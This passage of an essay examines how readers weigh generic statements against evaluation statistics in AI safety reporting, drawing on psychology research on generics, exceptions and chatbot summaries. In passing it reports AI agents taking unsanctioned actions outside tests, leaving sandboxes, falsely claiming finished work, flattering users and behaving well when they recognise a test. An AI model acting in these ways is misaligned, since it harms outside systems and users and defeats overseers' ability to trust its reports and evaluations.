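Tessler and colleagues propose fixing the model by dropping the assumption that all thresholds are equally likely. If high thresholds are more likely than low ones, a generic becomes stronger evidence. They leave the general proof to later work, but one special case is easy to check. If the chance that the threshold lies below h is h³ instead of h, the listener multiplies her prior by h³, as she would after seeing three positive cases.

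They also suggest a possible source for such thresholds. A speaker who used a very low threshold would be saying almost nothing, so a listener who assumes that speakers try to be informative will infer a higher one. She could then expect a similar threshold for the next generic she hears.

The new thresholds match how strongly people generalise from a generic, but they make it harder to explain why people accept generics about rare properties, including rare hazards, at all. With these thresholds, the generic is better than silence only when h³ is above the listener's average for h³. For the office manager, that average is 5% × 0.2³, or 0.0004, so the prevalence has to exceed 7.4%, where before it only had to exceed 1%. She would no longer accept the sentence about agents at a prevalence of 2%.

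### People who had both the claim and the count

Kushnir and Gelman (2016) ran the closest test of how people combine a general statement with a number, in *Translating testimonial claims into evidence for category-based induction*. They showed 933 American adults a video in which a character called Zorg said of objects called blickets, "This blicket makes the machine go", "Blickets make the machine go" or "All blickets make the machine go". Ten blickets then passed through the machine one at a time, and between one and ten of them set it off. Participants estimated what percentage of further blickets would do so.

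The published regression results imply these average estimates:

| Zorg's claim | After 1 of 10 | After 5 of 10 | After 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one blicket | 13% | 47% | 89% |
| Generic | 22% | 51% | 87% |
| "All" | 20% | 54% | 96% |

The generic statement made the most difference when the count was low. It raised the estimate by about nine points when the count was 1 of 10, but did not change it when the count was 10 of 10. Kushnir and Gelman suggest that generic statements make people resist using statistics in a straightforward way.

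Some of that pattern follows from addition, because an extra positive case changes a low count more than a high one. Among people who heard only about one blicket, each further blicket that worked raised the estimate by 8.4 points, close to the 8.3 that the uniform-prior formula gives. Among those who heard the generic, the increase was 7.2 points. The formula gives 7.1 if the generic is worth two cases and the count keeps its full weight, or if the generic is worth one case and the count gets three-quarters of its weight. The experiment is too imprecise to separate these two explanations, so people may have discounted the count slightly or not at all.

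These participants did not discount the count as heavily as in the earlier illustration. If they had treated the generic as ten cases and the count as a tenth of its actual size, each additional working blicket would have raised their estimates by less than one point. But they watched the ten trials themselves and answered immediately afterwards. Newspaper readers may discount a number more, because they only see a fraction partway through an article and may not think about agents again for a month.

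Participants also judged how much Zorg knew about blickets. After a generic or an "all" claim, they thought he knew less when few blickets worked, and people who thought he knew less gave lower estimates. The experiment did not vary his knowledge, so the lower estimates could have led people to think he knew less, rather than the reverse. If doubting a speaker's knowledge does lower estimates, publishing a count beside a sweeping claim may protect readers both by giving them the figure and by showing them that the writer exaggerates. But Zorg's mistakes were easy to see, while few readers know whether 8.2% should count against the sentence "AI agents attack systems outside their tests".

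### Keeping the gist and losing the figure

The observed-case model assumes that people combine both claims into one estimate of prevalence, but they may also store general and statistical beliefs separately. *Fuzzy-trace theory*, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, holds that people remember what they read in two forms, a verbatim version, such as "10 of 122", and a gist, or basic meaning, such as "agents sometimes attack outsiders". The verbatim version fades faster, and people tend to rely on the gist for decisions even while they can still recall the figure.

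A generic could then influence the reader's belief by supplying the gist. A reader who saw both claims might remember "agents attack outsiders" and forget the fraction. This corresponds to the right-hand column in the arithmetic above, where the count has lost most of its weight. The theory also implies that a change in a number matters far more if it changes the gist. A rise from 0% to 1% would therefore matter more than a rise from 8% to 9%, because only the first changes the gist, from "never" to "sometimes".

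In some research on personal health risks, a verbal summary outweighed a number. *How People Use Information About Changes in Infections and Disease Prevalence* (Jung and Albarracín, 2023) describes experiments in which people learned their risk of an invented pancreatic disease. Those told that their risk was 30% and above average were more concerned than those told that it was 60% and below average. This result fits with people relying on gist, but also with people having no idea what 30% meant for such a disease and using the comparison to interpret it.

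Jung and Albarracín found something similar for trends. They showed people graphs of infections rising or falling at different levels of prevalence. When both direction and prevalence varied, direction affected perceived risk more. People relied more on prevalence when all the graphs moved in the same direction. A reader of Anthropic's two results for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 might likewise remember that the rate fell but not that it was still 3.1%.

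### Stories beside statistics

News reports about AI often describe one incident at length and give the rate in passing. *The narrative bias revisited* (Betsch, Haase and colleagues, 2015) studied that combination with an invented vaccine. In the first experiment, 277 German students read that either 5% or 40% of vaccinated people had side effects, with a chart showing the figure. They then read 20 posts from an online forum, in which either one person or eight people reported side effects. The researchers compared how much the statistic and the posts affected three kinds of answer. In the table, a coefficient of 0 means no effect, and larger values mean a stronger effect.

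| Question | Effect of the statistic | Effect of the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage chance of side effects | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Chance, on a seven-point verbal scale | 0.56 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| How risky is the vaccination? | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Students mostly repeated the statistic when asked for a percentage, but the posts influenced them more than the statistic did when the question was about risk. About 96% of the students could still reproduce the statistic, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. This result fits fuzzy-trace theory's claim that people prefer to rely on gist, but it doesn't test the theory's claim about forgetting.

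The answers about risk also predicted whether people intended to get vaccinated. In a second experiment with 464 people, perceived risk was correlated with intention (r = −0.41), but the percentage estimate was not (r = 0.01). If a survey asked readers only for the probability of an AI attack, their estimates could be well calibrated and still not reveal the belief that guides what they do.

That second experiment tested *encounter frequency theory*, which holds that people count each story as one item and the statistic as one more. If the theory were right, eight reports of side effects among 20 posts should have had a different effect from four among ten. The share of posts reporting side effects changed perceived risk, but the number of posts did not. Betsch and colleagues conclude that people extract a rate from the stories and consider it alongside the official one. A consistent reader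 would do this too, but would give 20 forum posts far less weight than a large medical study.

Some of the influence of stories may be reasonable, because risk includes how bad the harm is, and the posts described fevers and rashes that the percentage left out. But the side effects in the posts were of similar, moderate severity, and the researchers varied the number of posts that reported them. Severity alone probably doesn't explain why eight such posts were so much more alarming than one.

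The order of questions had a large effect. When students estimated the percentage before rating the risk, the statistic became a stronger influence on their ratings than the posts (0.51 against 0.16). A journalist could try something similar by asking readers to guess the rate before describing the incident, although these experiments were not about AI.

### When the number gets too much weight

Other research points in the opposite direction. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two options, each better in one respect. They described one respect in numbers and the other in words or pictures, and varied which was which. People chose an option more often when its advantage was given in numbers. The researchers call this *quantification fixation* and attribute it to numbers being easier to compare.

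Suppose a company is choosing between two agents. One makes fewer false reports, and the other is less likely to delete files by mistake. If the false-report rates are given as percentages and the deletion risks as "low" and "moderate", quantification fixation pushes the company towards the first agent. If the developer swaps the formats, the bias pushes it towards the second, even though the agents are the same. Companies could therefore neglect a hazard that testers can only describe because they focus on one that testers can easily count.

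This need not contradict the vaccine experiments. An easily compared number has an advantage only when there is something to compare it with. People in the choice experiments saw two numbers side by side, whereas the vaccine participants judged one vaccine and had no second figure.

Even when people notice a number, they may ignore its size. In *Consumer Inferences and Heuristics Under Incomplete Information*, Yu (2025) studied cases where only one product's package displays a figure, such as milk labelled "8g protein per serving" beside milk with no protein claim. In seven preregistered studies, people judged a product more favourably when it displayed a figure for something desirable, even if the amount was low, and less favourably when the figure was for something undesirable. Yu calls this a *mere-presence effect*. It weakened when people had information about what counts as a high or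 low amount.

If the effect carries over, a developer that publishes "0.8% of runs" may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, and little better than one that publishes 8%. That would discourage disclosure. Adding the range found for comparable models should help, since a similar reference point helped the shoppers.

Yu's dissertation also found that people took rarer problems to be more severe when the description was general and in words, but took more common problems to be more severe when it was specific and numerical. So "such attacks are rare" might make each attack seem worse, and an attack reported in "10 of 122 runs" might seem worse than one reported in "1 of 122", though neither statement gives any information about severity. A reader who combines the two claims may therefore be merging two guesses about severity as well as two about frequency.

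### Averaging numbers and adding up words

Readers also have to combine claims of the same kind, as when two assessors judge one model. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that people combine numbers differently from words. When two advisers each say an event has a 60% chance, people tend to average the forecasts and stay near 60%, but when both say it is "likely", people tend to conclude that it is "very likely".

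The right response depends on whether the advisers share their evidence. Suppose the starting chance is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Evidence that raises the chance to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the second adviser has separate evidence of the same strength, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a chance of 69%, so averaging would be too cautious. If both advisers read the same report, the chance is still 60%, and moving to "very likely" would count the same evidence twice.

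Safety assessments often share evidence, because outside reviewers may rely partly on tests that the developer ran. If people add up words at the low end of the scale too, a developer's "low" and a reviewer's "low" could become "very low" in a customer's mind. Two estimates of "about 2%" would be less likely to lower the customer's estimate in this way, which is a reason to prefer numbers even if people understand each word precisely. When the assessors have worked independently, this reasoning favors words instead, because people who average the two figures would gain too little confidence from the agreement.

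### Where the accounts predict different things

Changing the size of the test would help distinguish between the accounts. If the institute had found unsanctioned actions in 1,000 of 12,200 independent runs, the rate would still be 8.2%. In the observed-case model, a generic that counts as three cases would then raise the estimate by about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for the smaller test. If readers keep only the gist, the generic should have about the same effect in both tests, because "agents sometimes attack outsiders" summarises either result.

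A delay between reading and judging should also matter. Under the observed-case model, a reader who still remembers the count a week later has no reason to change her estimate, but fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the generic will gain influence as memory of the count fades. Kushnir and Gelman questioned their participants immediately, so the participants' fairly rational answers show only how people combine a generic with a count they have just learned.

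The accounts also differ on how the size of the rate affects a reader. If the rate fell from 8.2% to 0.82% over the same number of runs, a reader who used the count would sharply lower her estimate. The mere-presence effect predicts little change unless she also had a figure for other agents. Quantification fixation predicts that the number would influence her most when she was choosing between two agents and had a rate for each.

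As in the vaccine study, the account that the results appear to support could depend on the question researchers ask. In an experiment on AI claims, researchers would need to ask readers for both a percentage and a risk rating, in varying order, and to measure what readers would do, such as whether they would let the agent work unattended.

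## Why some safety claims survive counter-evidence

Suppose an agent once attacked a computer outside its test. Its developer then runs it 100 more times, and it behaves well every time. A reader should now doubt some claims about the agent but can keep others almost unchanged, partly because a claim's form determines which observations count against it. Readers may also hold on to a claim more firmly than its form justifies. The point about form is a matter of logic and applies directly to AI. The evidence about readers comes from experiments using claims about animals, groups of people and invented creatures, so applying it to AI claims is an inference.

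### What would count against each form

In this table, X is an attack on a computer outside the test. The figures assume independent runs under the conditions the claim describes.

| Claim | What would count against it | What 100 clean runs would show |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent never does X" | One confirmed case | Some support, but no proof |
| "The agent does X in under 1% of runs" | Four or more cases in 100 runs | Weak support |
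| "The agent does X in 8% of runs" | Two or fewer cases in 100 runs, or 15 or more | Strong evidence against the claim |
| "The agent does X" | A rate below the reader's acceptance threshold | Depends on the threshold |
| "The agent can do X" | A demonstration that X is impossible, or that every recorded case was an error | Almost nothing |

Claims that use "never" are the easiest to disprove because, like claims that use "all", they are false if there is a single exception. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* gives the example of a boy who does not play with trucks. He disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks".

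A claim that an agent does X in "under 1%" of runs should survive a single case of X. An agent with a rate of exactly 1% has a 63% chance of doing X at least once in 100 runs, but only a 1.8% chance of doing it four or more times, so four cases would be evidence against the claim. A journalist who presents one incident as proof that "under 1%" was false has read it as "never". Anthropic's "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" is consistent with almost 100 attempts in every million completions.

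Results can count against a claimed rate of 8% by being too low or too high. If the rate is 8%, the chance of two or fewer cases in 100 runs is 1.1%, and the chance of 15 or more is 1.3%.

The statement "The agent does X" includes no rate to test, so each reader has to supply one. The office manager in the earlier invented example would call such a statement true if the agent did X in 2% of runs. At that rate, 100 runs without X would still have a 13% chance of happening, so she can reasonably keep the claim after seeing them. A colleague who requires a rate of at least 10% should drop it, because at 10% the chance is about 0.003%. Neither has written down her threshold, so either could lower it after seeing the results and keep calling the statement true.

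One confirmed case is enough to establish the claim "the agent can do X", and later good behaviour does not disprove it. To disprove the claim, a critic would have to show that the agent lacks the means, perhaps because its computer has no network connection, or that the scorer mistook a simulated target for a real one.

### One hundred clean runs

If an agent did X in 8% of runs, the chance of seeing 100 runs without X would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%, so anyone who believed the 8% figure should abandon it after seeing such a result. The claim "the agent can do X" is compatible with any rate above zero, and an agent that does X once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of not doing it in 100. If a reader initially thought this rate and a rate of zero were equally likely, her confidence that the agent can do X should fall only from 50% to 47.5% after the 100 runs.

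A reader who believed that a model attacks in 8% of runs, and then learns that the rate is 1 in 1,000, is right to keep believing that it can attack. But she should worry much less, because the hazard remains while the risk is far smaller. In 10,000 runs, she would have expected 800 attacks and should now expect 10. If she retreats from "it does this in 8% of runs" to "well, it can do this", she has changed her claim a great deal, but she may not notice because both sentences sound like the same warning.

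Test runs in which an agent behaves well are evidence only against claims that it misbehaves in similar conditions. If it behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, the runs show little about its behaviour elsewhere.

### The same test for reassurances

Reassurances come in the same range of forms as warnings, and the same kinds of evidence count against them.

| What would count against it | Reassurance | Warning |
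|---|---|---|
| One case | "The model never leaves its sandbox" | "Every model deceives its users" |
| A different rate | "The model leaves its sandbox in under 1% of runs" | "The model leaves its sandbox in 8% of runs" |
| No agreed observation | "The model is safe" | "The model is dangerous" |
| Almost nothing that happens later | "We found no evidence that the model leaves its sandbox" | "The model can leave its sandbox" |

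"The model is safe", like "the agent does X", doesn't specify what evidence would count against it. After an incident, the developer can reply that nothing is perfectly safe, or that a customer misused the model. Such replies may be correct, but the developer can make them after every incident. The claim would become testable if the developer stated in advance how many incidents, and of what severity, would make it stop calling the model safe. Similarly, a critic who calls the model dangerous could say how long it would have to operate without an incident to change her mind.

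"We found no evidence of X" describes a past search, so a later attack does not make it false. Even a small search can support the statement. If an agent attacks in 8% of runs, a developer that makes only 10 runs has a 43% chance of seeing no attack, and could then honestly publish it. Readers therefore need to know how thoroughly the developer searched.

People may have good reason to react more strongly to one attack than to one clean run. Suppose the true attack rate is either 8% or 0.1%. An attack is 80 times as likely at the higher rate, while a clean run is only about 1.09 times as likely at the lower one, so it takes about 53 clean runs to cancel out one attack. A critic who sees one attack and then ignores 500 clean runs is giving the attack far more weight than this justifies.

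### Glippets that don't love to play with toys

In an early experiment, Chambers, Graham and Turner (2008) tested whether preschool children hold on to a general statement after seeing an exception. The children met unfamiliar creatures and heard either "Pagons are friendly" or "These pagons are friendly". They then met an unfriendly pagon and had to say whether a new one was friendly. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall (2019), in *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, report that the children said the new pagon was friendly 65% of the time if they had heard "Pagons are friendly", but only 27% if they had heard "These pagons are friendly". Only the first figure was significantly above chance.

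The wording clearly mattered, but the 65% alone doesn't show that children ignored the unfriendly pagon. We would also need to know what they would have said without it.

Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues make this comparison in two similar experiments with four- and five-year-olds and adults. Participants saw two creatures and learned, for example, that "Glippets love to play with toys". In the second experiment, they then saw one or three glippets that did not. Finally, everyone said whether a new glippet loved to play with toys. Half the participants heard about "striking" properties instead, such as loving to play with fire. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

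| Exceptions seen | Adults, neutral property | Adults, striking property | Children, neutral property | Children, striking property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 90% | 89% | 63% |
| One | 71% | 56% | 64% | 42% |
| Three | 55% | 38% | 63% | 19% |

A single exception lowered the share of "yes" answers in every group, by 26% to 38% of its starting level. The number of exceptions also affected adults' answers, but it affected children's answers only for striking properties. For other properties, the children's figures were almost equal, at 64% and 63%, but this could easily be a coincidence because each group of children who saw exceptions had only eight members.

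The adults do not seem especially stubborn. If a generic counts as four positive cases, the observed-case model from the previous section, with a uniform prior, gives a new glippet an 83% chance of having the property before any exception, 71% after one and 56% after three. The last two figures almost match the adults' shares of "yes" answers for neutral properties. This is only a rough check, because a share of "yes" answers is not a probability estimate. Someone who thinks the chance is 71% might say "yes" every time.

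Going from one exception to three lowered the adults' "yes" answers by about 17 points, whether or not the property was striking. The researchers had expected a smaller drop for striking properties, because people accept "sharks attack people" although very few sharks do. Another group of adults, who heard no general statement, rated the likelihood of the striking properties at 32 out of 100 on average, not far below the 38% who still said "yes" after three exceptions.

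If adults treat AI hazards in the same way, a few clear exceptions could undo much of the effect of a frightening general statement. But the hazards in the study, such as loving to play with fire or to shout one's own name, were mild. The participants also saw the exceptions straight after the claim, while someone who reads a warning about AI may not see a test result that shows no problem until months later.

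### Red horns and no horns

An exception to a general statement can lack the property or have something else in its place. If the statement is "Wugs have blue horns", a wug with no horns and a wug with red horns are both exceptions. Simmons and Gelman (2025), in *The role of exceptions in children's and adults' judgments about generic statements*, tested whether people treat these two kinds of exception alike. In their first two studies, 560 adults and 141 children aged 5 to 11 judged general statements about invented animals. Each statement came with pictures of six animals. Some had the property, and the rest either lacked it or had an alternative.

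Both adults and children were less likely to accept the statement when the exceptions had an alternative property, such as red horns. In a third study, 120 adults and 97 children chose between the two kinds of set, and the result was the same.

This fits part of Leslie's account of generics, which holds that people's judgements depend on the kind of exception as well as the number. She says people reject "books are paperbacks" because the exceptions have an equally concrete property of their own, a hard cover. She also expected this alternative property to matter most when it was easy to notice, but Simmons and Gelman found that this made no difference.

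Test reports could produce a similar effect. In the invented spreadsheet test, the agent told the user about the missing file in 194 of 200 runs. A report could put this as "In 194 runs the agent did not claim to have finished" or "In 194 runs the agent told the user that the file was missing". If the animal result carries over, the second wording should do more to weaken the belief that AI agents claim to have finished work they have not done, because it describes an alternative behavior. It is also more informative, since the first wording would also fit an agent that crashed. Reports of clean runs should therefore include what the system did instead.

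### Exceptions people already know about

Other experiments use true statements about real animals. In earlier work that Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues describe, people read a short text and then judged sentences such as "tigers have stripes". Some texts mentioned exceptions, such as albino tigers.

| Form | Accepted after a neutral text | Accepted after a text about exceptions |
|---|---|---|
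| "Tigers have stripes" | 99% | 87% |
| "All tigers have stripes" | 81% | 48% |

The form of the statement made a large difference. More surprisingly, almost half of the participants accepted "all tigers have stripes" just after reading about tigers without stripes. A single exception disproves a strict claim, but some readers may interpret the claim loosely enough to keep believing it. For example, they could read "never" in "the model never leaves its sandbox" as "never in normal use".

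Wajda and Karczewski (2025), in *Generics and Context*, repeated the test with 577 Polish speakers. For plural generics, such as "Lions have manes", the odds of a "true" answer were 14% higher after a neutral text than after one about exceptions, a difference that could be due to chance. For singular generics, such as "A lion has a mane", the odds were 42% higher, a statistically significant but small effect. One explanation Wajda and Karczewski offer is that some people took the singular sentence to be about a particular lion.

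These studies show that people tolerate exceptions, but they are weak evidence that people resist counter-evidence. Most adults already know that tigers have stripes and that a few unusual tigers don't change this, so the texts reminded them of exceptions without giving them much reason to change their minds. A reader of AI news who learns that an agent behaved well in 100 runs may be learning something new about how common the behaviour is, which makes her more like the people who learned about the glippets.

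### Keeping the rule or keeping the fact

When a case contradicts a general rule, a person can give up the rule or decide that something is wrong with the case. Swan, Chambers and Revlin (2013), in *Scope of Real Beliefs in Belief Revision*, gave 77 students such problems, using rules that other students had assessed beforehand. Both versions below start with the rule "all whales are mammals".

In one version, students also knew that a certain creature was not a mammal and therefore not a whale. They then had to assume that it was a whale. They could restore consistency by giving up either the rule that whales are mammals or the fact that the creature was not a mammal. In such problems, they kept the rule 84% of the time.

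In the other version, students knew that the creature was a whale and therefore a mammal, and had to assume that it was not a mammal. They could give up either the rule that whales are mammals or the fact that the creature was a whale. They kept the rule only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Neither choice is logically better in either version, so the difference in results came from how the contradiction arose.

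The order in which readers learn the same evidence about an AI incident might similarly affect what they conclude. Suppose the rule is "this model never leaves its sandbox". Investigators first find that some agent has left a sandbox, then identify it as this model. If readers reason as the students did, most will keep the rule and start to doubt that the agent really left. If investigators instead identify the model first and then discover that it left, about half will give up the rule.

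Applying this result to safety claims goes beyond what the study tested. The students were following an instruction to assume something odd about whales, while an incident report gives readers real reasons to believe what it describes. The students were also very sure of most of the rules, and few readers are that sure of a claim about a new model.

In a later experiment, Swan and colleagues put numbers into the rules. One group of students read that a small share of a category had the property, as in "5 bees out of 104 insects have wings", and another read that a large share did. Students in both groups mostly kept the rule, and the size of the share had no significant effect. This doesn't show that they ignored the numbers, because one wingless bee does not contradict a statement about 5 out of 104, and keeping such a statement is usually correct. Similarly, one successful attack is no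 reason to drop a claim that 8% of attacks succeed.

### What happens when someone corrects a generic

A correction can deny a general statement about a group or replace it with a statement about one member. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) describes an experiment that compared the two. Children heard one speaker say "Zarpies have striped hair" about an invented group of people. A second speaker replied either "No they don't!" or "No, this Zarpie has striped hair". Children held stronger *essentialist* beliefs after the first reply than after the second, meaning they thought of Zarpies as a natural kind of person with a shared inner nature.

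The denial rejected the claim about hair, but both speakers still talked about Zarpies as a kind one can generalise about. Narrowing the claim to one Zarpie avoided this. By analogy, "AI agents do not lie about their work" would contradict "AI agents lie about their work" but leave readers with the idea that all agents behave alike. "This agent falsely reported success in 6 of 200 runs" would also challenge that idea.

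In two studies with 497 children aged four to seven, *Speaking of Kinds* (2022) found that correcting a general statement about a category changed only some of what children had inferred from it. When an adult narrowed the statement to a single individual, children were less likely to think that belonging to the category explained how its members behaved. Only broadening the statement to a larger category, for example from "boys" to "kids", made children less likely to endorse gender norms. Neither correction changed whether children thought a feature was inherited, and the effects on their predictions about new members of the category were mixed.

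Replying to a generic statement with the opposite generic may be a poor strategy. Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026), in *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their three- to five-year-old children. Parents who used more generics had children with stronger gender stereotypes, even when the generics went against the stereotype, as in "Girls are good at soccer too!" The researchers suggest pointing to a particular girl instead. Their study measured how parents already talked, so it can't show that the generics caused the stereotypes.

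### From children and invented animals to adults and AI

The evidence on corrections comes from children, and there are reasons to expect weaker effects in adults reading about AI. Rhodes and colleagues report that adults are more sensitive than children to what a generic says, as well as to its form. They also predict that generics will not lead people to essentialise artefacts such as hammers, because people do not think of these as having an inner nature. They make no prediction about chatbots, which are artefacts but, unlike hammers, can talk. Narrowing a claim to the system tested is still good advice for AI, because it makes the claim more accurate whatever its psychological effect.

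The findings on exceptions have a firmer basis, because adults took part and responded in much the same way as children. But each exception in those experiments was a different glippet, and an AI test can produce two kinds of exception. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs. Those 34 runs are exceptions within one system. Five other models took no unsanctioned action in any run, which makes them exceptions within the category "AI agents". The glippet experiments are closer to the second kind, so they show little about how readers react when one system behaves well on most occasions.

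Another limitation is that these experiments used invented animals, about which readers have no prior opinions or interests. A reader who owns shares in an AI company or has campaigned to ban AI may resist evidence from a clean test or an attack for reasons unrelated to grammar, and none of the experiments measured that.

### Two beliefs about the same mosquitoes

The psychologists Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian (2017) offer a deeper explanation of why people may keep believing a general claim after learning a number that seems to count against it. They argue that *generic beliefs* and *statistical beliefs* are distinct. Someone can believe that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus while knowing that under 1% of them do, and see no contradiction. If the generic belief were just a vague version of the statistical one, learning the exact figure should correct it. Instead, she keeps both and can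 still act on the generic belief when she hears a mosquito in her bedroom.

Bian and Cimpian discussed whether people who accurately estimate statistics about a group can still hold misleading stereotypes about it. The same argument could apply to AI. If a developer publishes "under 1% of runs", this may correct the percentage readers give when asked, but the statement "AI agents attack strangers" may still affect whether they let an agent use their computer.

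A figure that disproves a claim about "most" members of a group can still support the generic claim about that group. Rhodes and colleagues describe research in which people learned that 25% of Democrats support affirmative action. They tended to reject "most Democrats support affirmative action", but they accepted "Democrats support affirmative action" if they also knew that only 5% of Republicans did.

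Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2009), in *Generics, prevalence, and default inferences*, tested whether generic beliefs affect judgements about individuals. They gave 29 people statements such as "Jumpy is a tick" and asked how confident they were that Jumpy carried Lyme disease. The same people separately judged general statements such as "ticks carry Lyme disease". Another 17 people estimated how common each property was.

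For striking properties, people who accepted the generic statement judged 65% of the time that a new individual had the property, compared with 15% for people who rejected it. Yet the average prevalence estimate for these properties was 33%. The researchers concluded that accepting a generic statement leads people to expect the property in each new individual more than their prevalence estimates justified.

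The gap between 65% and 15% is less conclusive than it looks. The prevalence estimates came from other people, so those who accepted "ticks carry Lyme disease" may have thought that more ticks carry it than those estimates suggest. A better comparison is between striking properties and common properties whose generics people tend to reject, such as being right-handed among Canadians. The common properties had an average prevalence estimate of 60%, almost twice that of the striking ones. People were still about equally confident that an individual had the property (0.6 for common properties and 0.7 for striking ones, on a scale from −3 to 3), so something other than estimated prevalence was affecting their answers.

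Zhang, Leslie and colleagues propose in *Learning about Inductive Potential from Generic Statements* that a generic statement teaches people both how common a feature is and whether the category is a good basis for generalising. On this account, someone who hears "Climbers drive Subarus" learns that Subarus are common among climbers and that climbers are a group worth generalising about. A low percentage could correct the belief about how common the feature is without changing the belief about the category. Someone who learns that only 1% of AI agents attack strangers might still think that being an AI agent is what best predicts how a system will behave, although the particular model and its safeguards may matter more.

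Readers can also remember a claim in a form that is harder to disprove. Rhodes and colleagues note that adults often remember statements with "all", "most" or "many" as generics, though they don't do this for statements with "some". For example, "most agents misreport their work" is false if only 40% of them do. If a reader remembers the claim as "agents misreport their work", the 40% figure no longer disproves it.

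Numbers can still change beliefs formed from generic statements. In the blicket experiment in the previous section, people who had heard a generic still raised their estimates as more blickets worked, and adults in the glippet experiments said "yes" less often after each increase in exceptions. But participants in these experiments were asked about new members of the category, not whether they still accepted the general sentence. If Bian and Cimpian's argument is right, a clean test will reduce readers' acceptance of "AI agents attack strangers" less than it reduces their estimate of how often agents do so. Researchers could check this by measuring both before and after readers see the test result.

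### When a reader is right to keep the claim

Many philosophers and linguists would say that a reader who tolerates exceptions to a generic statement is often interpreting it correctly. Wajda and Karczewski summarise several such theories. In one, "birds fly" describes what is normal for birds, so ostriches are not counterexamples. In another, the sentence gives a default, so a listener may assume that a particular bird flies until she learns that it is a penguin. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues add the causal reading mentioned earlier, in which a generic statement describes what members of a kind are disposed to do.

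When safety researchers make a general statement, they are often describing a mechanism. For example, a researcher might say that language models flatter their users because training rewards answers that users like. She could fairly keep that claim after seeing a model solve a thousand arithmetic problems without flattery, because the claim doesn't imply that models flatter users who aren't seeking praise.

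Suppose a researcher claims that language models flatter users because training rewards it. Critics should test what this claim predicts, which is that flattery will be more common where users reveal what they want to hear and will become rarer if developers remove the reward. If a model flatters no one in 500 conversations where people ask for praise of their own poems, that counts against the claim. It would be stronger evidence against the claim if removing the reward made no difference. A claim about a mechanism can therefore be easier to disprove than a general statement such as "models flatter users", provided its author says when the mechanism should operate.

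Calling a counterexample an exception is a poor defence of a general claim if the exceptions are only explained after they appear. Penguins are a fair exception to "birds fly" because a biologist can say in advance which birds can't fly. If a researcher instead decides, each time a test finds no problem, that the conditions must have been wrong, her claim can't be used to predict what a test will find.

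Developers can also defend reassurances by treating counterexamples as exceptions. "The model stays within its authorised scope" might describe what the model normally does, with misconfigured prompts causing the exceptions. But the UK AI Security Institute found such prompts in only some of the runs with unsanctioned actions, so they cannot excuse all of those runs.

Repeating the test with correct prompts would show how far the faulty prompts excuse the failures. If the rate of unsanctioned actions stayed near 8.2%, the developer would have to stop blaming the prompts. At that rate, the chance of seeing no unsanctioned action in 122 new, independent runs would be about 0.003%. If that happened, the developer could fairly say that the prompts, or something else that had changed between the two tests, explained the earlier failures. The warning that the model can attack outsiders when its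 instructions are wrong would still be true.

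## How evaluation numbers become general statements in summaries and news

Most people learn of an evaluation result from an abstract, a press release, a headline or a chatbot's summary. Each time the result is rewritten, it can lose the denominator, the test conditions or the name of the model, and it often becomes an unquantified general statement. Researchers have counted such changes in psychology articles and in chatbot summaries of science and medicine. For AI evaluations, the evidence comes from individual cases, including the news coverage of UK AISI's 122-run test.

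### Generics in research papers

Scientists often write the generic statements themselves. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, suspected that pressure to reach broad audiences leads researchers to make bolder, less precise claims. They analysed nearly 1,150 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 and found generics in 89% of the research summaries, according to UC Santa Cruz (2019). Callanan contrasts "what the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "what 5-year-olds do". Most studies in developmental psychology use white, middle-class children, so the second wording covers many children unlike those the researchers tested.

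In a plain-language account for TheScienceBreaker, DeJesus adds that readers judged findings to be more important when the wording was generic. Tense alone may not have this effect, since Clelland and Haigh found that it made no significant difference in health headlines. The 89% includes summaries with only one generic, even if the next sentence describes the sample, and it doesn't measure how many of the generics lacked support.

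### Ten chatbots and 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared chatbot summaries with the original texts. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic statement, described a result in the present tense or recommended an action. One original abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period.

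Of 100 original abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of 100 from medical journals. Leading medical journals commonly report results in the past tense, which suggests that an editorial convention can keep many generics out of abstracts.

The table covers the medical abstracts and shows how many more summaries than originals had a generalised conclusion, first when the researchers only asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

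| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |

Only 80 of the 100 abstracts had a narrow conclusion that a chatbot could broaden. When asked for accuracy, LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 73 of those 80, or 91%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 8, or 10%.

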